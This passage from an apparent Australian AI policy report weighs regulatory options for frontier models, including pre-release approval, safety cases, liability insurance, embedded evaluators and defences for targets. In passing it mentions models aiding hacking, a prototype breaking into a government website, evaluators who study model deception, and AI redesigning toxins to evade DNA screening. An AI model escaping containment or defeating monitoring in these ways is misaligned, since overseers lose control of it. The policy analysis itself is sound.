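Two cases test the argument for relying on existing law. In the first, a hospital's résumé screener rejected the nurse Mei because the model inside it undervalues overseas qualifications. Australian law already forbids discrimination in hiring, and an apparently neutral requirement can be unlawful if it is unreasonable and disadvantages people of one ethnic origin. The hospital can't avoid responsibility on the grounds that software, rather than a recruiter, applied the requirement.

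Mei can't easily detect a pattern because only the hospital has the records that would show it. Parliament could fix much of this by amending employment law to require employers to notify applicants and compare each year who gets shortlisted. Neither requirement would need a definition of general-purpose AI. The fault in the American model would remain, but other employers would have a reason to look for it and complain to their supplier.

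In the second case, someone uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's computers, break in and demand a ransom. Hacking and extortion are already crimes, so the usual remedy in a gap analysis would be better enforcement or heavier penalties. These may do little if the attacker is anonymous and lives abroad.

The hospital could sue the developer for negligence. It would have to show which model the attacker had used, what a careful developer would have done, and why the developer should pay for a stranger's crime. Even if it won, its patients would already have gone without treatment. No general Australian law requires the developer to test a model's hacking ability before release.

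By the Productivity Commission's own standard, an AI-specific law is justified here because a technology-neutral one can't adequately reduce the risk. The report gives car safety as a precedent. As well as outlawing dangerous driving, Australia requires each model of car to meet design rules before anyone can import it, because drivers can't be expected to find faults in the brakes. A deployer is in much the same position with a general-purpose model.

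The case for less regulation is therefore good for most uses of AI but poor for the most capable models. This supports a narrow law on frontier developers and amendments to existing law for other uses, which is close to what the government announced in 2026.

### Six stronger measures

Duties are sufficient only if they cover the risk, the required measures work, companies comply, and the rules keep up with the technology. The table shows which of these conditions each stronger measure would do most to help meet. The ratings are this report's own.

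| Measure | Condition it would mainly repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Compliance: nobody can sell an unapproved model | Delay |
| Safety case | Measures that work: the developer must show that the risk is low enough | Specialist staff at the company and the regulator |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Compliance: carelessness becomes expensive | Premiums |
| Standards a regulator can update | Keeping up | Frequent changes for companies to follow |
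| Evaluators inside companies | Compliance: an outsider can check what is happening | Salaries, and some risk to trade secrets |
| Protection of targets | Coverage: it works against models that no Australian law reaches | New computer systems for hospitals and others |

### Approval before release

Under an approval system, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it. The idea is popular in Australia, where 69% of the 1,058 people CHOICE surveyed in January 2024 wanted an independent third party to assess the risks of AI products before consumers could get them.

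Australia's medicines regulator, which works this way, has up to 255 working days to assess a new medicine. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. If AI models took that long to assess, Australians would still be waiting for Fable 5. Hospitals that wanted to use the newest model to find flaws in their software would also be waiting, while attackers abroad already had it.

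A shorter deadline would help, but the regulator would also need a standard for approval, which does not yet exist for general-purpose models. Without published criteria, approval can become arbitrary, as critics already complain about licensing in practice in the United States. Approval at release would also have come too late for the Medicare portal.

### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case for every offshore installation. Australia has a similar rule, and an operator can't run a platform until the regulator accepts its case.

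Suppose a regulator set a limit of one serious attack on a hospital per 1,000 years for each model. The developer might argue as follows, with numbers invented here for illustration. Skilled attackers will ask the model for help 2,000 times a year. Its safeguards will fail 1% of the time, monitoring will miss 5% of those failures, and one in 100 of the remaining attackers will succeed because of the model's help:

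2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 attacks a year

That is one attack per century, ten times the limit, so the developer would have to improve something before release. The regulator could also question the assumptions. If attackers who beat the safeguards also beat the monitoring half the time, the estimate rises to one attack every ten years.

The main objection is that nobody knows these numbers well, and a company that wants to release a model will tend to choose convenient ones. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review later found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case is only as good as the person checking it for flaws, so the regulator would need staff who could do that for AI.

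### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a developer pays for certain harms even if nobody can prove it was careless. Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to pay for them. An insurer that would have to pay for a cyberattack has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more if they are weak, so it does some of a regulator's work. American nuclear power companies have had to carry liability insurance since the 1950s.

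The premium is hard to set. If a model has a one-in-100 chance each year of causing A$5 billion in damage, the fair premium is A$50 million. If the chance is one in 1,000, the fair premium is A$5 million. The insurer can't tell which estimate is right from a few years without a disaster. It might charge far too much, refuse to cover the worst harms, or set a limit well below the possible damage. The victim would still have to show which model was involved.

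Liability is worth clarifying even without insurance. In 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that product safety, contract and negligence law would need strengthening whatever happened to the guardrails. It planned to watch the EU's proposed directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025. The government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would punish a careless company but would not by itself compensate the hospital.

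Compulsory insurance should apply only to developers of the most capable models. A student who publishes a recipe model, for example, would struggle to buy a policy covering everything strangers might do with it.

### Standards that a regulator can update

If a regulator writes the technical details, it can change a test when researchers discover a new kind of attack, without asking Parliament to amend the Act.

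Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has shown roughly how fast a regulator can act under existing law. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, eSafety asked the search industry to revise a draft code to cover generative AI. It registered the revised code in September 2023, ten months after the launch of ChatGPT, and the code took effect in March 2024. Parliament will have taken much longer to receive its first bill on frontier AI. But even the 16 months from ChatGPT's launch to the code taking effect is longer than open-weight models now take to catch up with the frontier in hacking.

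Businesses may object that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. The regulator could reduce this problem by revising standards on fixed dates and making emergency changes only for serious dangers. Parliament could still set the acceptable level of risk and let the regulator update only the tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company on behalf of an outside party. Unlike a visiting tester, who sees the finished model for a few weeks, an embedded evaluator can, in principle, read training logs, talk to engineers and notice if the company quietly drops a safety test from the schedule.

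Two companies began trying this in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the non-profit METR access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR and three other organisations. These are Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to examine what happens inside a model.

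| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | About as much as employees | Whatever falls within each agreed scope |
| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

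Both companies have given up a good deal of control, and some redaction is necessary because a report that explained exactly how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers. But the company decides what is confidential, and its request to delay a report can matter a lot if the model goes on sale in the meantime. Scope also matters, because an assessor whose agreement covered only finished models would have no reason to look at the logs of a prototype that had broken into a government website. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

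The comparison with banks also leaves out the examiners' legal powers. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and they report to an agency that can give the bank orders. METR is at both companies because they invited it. Access also isn't enough if supervisors don't act on what they find. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its own supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time.

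A law could build on these arrangements by giving evaluators access to models in training, letting them report serious incidents to the regulator at once, and setting a maximum delay for everything else. Finding enough evaluators would probably be harder than paying them. METR already appears on both companies' lists, and Australia's parliamentary committee now wants independent experts inside the leading developers as well. If each evaluator cost A$500,000 a year, a team of six would cost A$3 million, which is very little for a frontier developer.

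### Protecting the targets

Organisations can strengthen their own defences without any AI developer's cooperation. A hospital that repairs a flaw in its systems is safer from every attacker, including one using a downloaded Chinese model with no safeguards. Digital Watch reports that the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to replace or isolate old systems, prepare for incidents and use AI for their own defence.

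Biology has a similar checkpoint. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus would probably need to order DNA from a company that makes it. Many of these companies compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. AI can weaken the check by redesigning a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed this in the journal *Science* in 2025, then helped to update the screening software. On average, the updated tools caught 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. But screening is voluntary in most countries, so a criminal can look for a supplier that doesn't do it.

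The main objection to protecting targets is that it moves the cost from the companies that create a risk to the people who face it. For example, a public hospital would have to pay for new computers because an AI company released a better hacking tool, though a levy on frontier developers could cover part of the bill. Some people also can't be protected by a software update, such as a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her.

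### What compliance costs

The Productivity Commission doesn't estimate what the ten guardrails would cost a business. The closest official figures are from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. It expected an average high-risk system to cost about €170,000, with compliance adding €6,000 to €7,000 and checking that compliance adding another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these would add 5% to 9% to the system's cost.

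A company without a quality management system would pay much more. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large medical device company already has such a system, but the cost could exceed a three-person start-up's yearly revenue. All these figures predate ChatGPT and describe high-risk systems, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of testing a frontier model.

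Such costs can fall more heavily on small companies, as privacy law shows. In an international survey used by the Productivity Commission, the largest companies spent less than 0.02% of their revenue on privacy, while the smallest spent at least 0.5%. The share is smaller for large companies because their need for lawyers doesn't grow in proportion to their number of customers. In Question 12 of its 2024 consultation, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked how to reduce this burden on small and medium-sized businesses. The most effective way is to exempt most of them, as the 2026 duties do.

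### Whether rules slow investment

The best evidence that digital regulation can discourage investment comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a strict privacy law that took effect in 2018. According to studies that the Productivity Commission cites, venture investment in European technology firms fell by 24% relative to the United States, and the number of new apps entering the market halved. The Commission acknowledges that most of this evidence is short-term and that the law also affected many American firms, which makes the comparison less reliable.

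These are large effects, but the GDPR covers almost any organisation that holds personal data about people in Europe. A law that covered only a handful of frontier developers would exempt nearly all start-ups, so the GDPR's effects are more reason to worry about the 2024 design than about the 2026 one.

Australian businesses complained mostly about uncertainty. The Australian Information Industry Association told the Productivity Commission that the unfinished proposals had created a "wait-and-see" effect. The software company MYOB wanted to know what was happening to the guardrails, and the medical cannabis company Montu said that a lack of clear rules created risks of its own. A government can end this uncertainty either by passing a clear law or by dropping the proposal. Changing policy twice in 26 months probably created more uncertainty than either would have.

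Adoption also varies widely for reasons other than AI law. In early 2025, 82% of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees used AI, compared with 33% of those with fewer than five, though neither group faced mandatory guardrails.

### What Australia can enforce against foreign developers

Most highly capable models come from companies that Australia can't inspect without their cooperation. It has four main ways to put pressure on them.

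Australia's strongest leverage over companies is access to its market, which the November duties would make conditional on compliance. Australia was among the ten countries with the highest ChatGPT use per person in March 2024. But it has only about 27 million people, and a company can threaten to leave. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in protest at a law on payments to publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amendments. A ban also does little about models that people can download.

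The government can also set conditions as a customer, possibly without a new Act. A contract could require a developer to report any break-out, including one during training, within 72 hours. The Reserve Bank of Australia suggested certifying AI providers against a standard, as the government already does for companies that host its data. Contract conditions would bind only companies that want government work, but a certificate could also be useful to banks and hospitals.

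Data centres give Australia something physical to regulate. Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* sets out the conditions announced in July, which deal with where large data centres may be built and how they get power and water. The government could add safety conditions, such as requiring developers to keep models in training off the open internet. But these would cover little of the world's AI. The Productivity Commission cites an estimate that in May 2025 the United States had almost three quarters of the specialised computing power for AI, while all the countries outside the United States, China and the EU, including Australia, had less than 7% between them. A developer that dislikes the conditions can also build elsewhere, and The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the government as trying to punish poor safety without discouraging investment.

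Joint action would make it harder to play countries off against each other. The Productivity Commission thinks Australia should generally be a "regulation taker" that follows international rules, but it found no international consensus. As of December 2025, places with broad AI laws accounted for about 35% of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and those with no such law for 49%.

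Australia could copy the parts that work without waiting for a consensus. It could accept the same incident report that a company sends to the EU, with a shorter deadline if necessary, which would add little paperwork for the developer. It could also share testing with other countries. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has already committed the AI Safety Institute to working with its counterparts abroad, and Britain's institute has far more experience of breaking models' safeguards. If several countries agreed to restrict a model that failed the same test, a developer that refused to fix it would lose much more than the Australian market.
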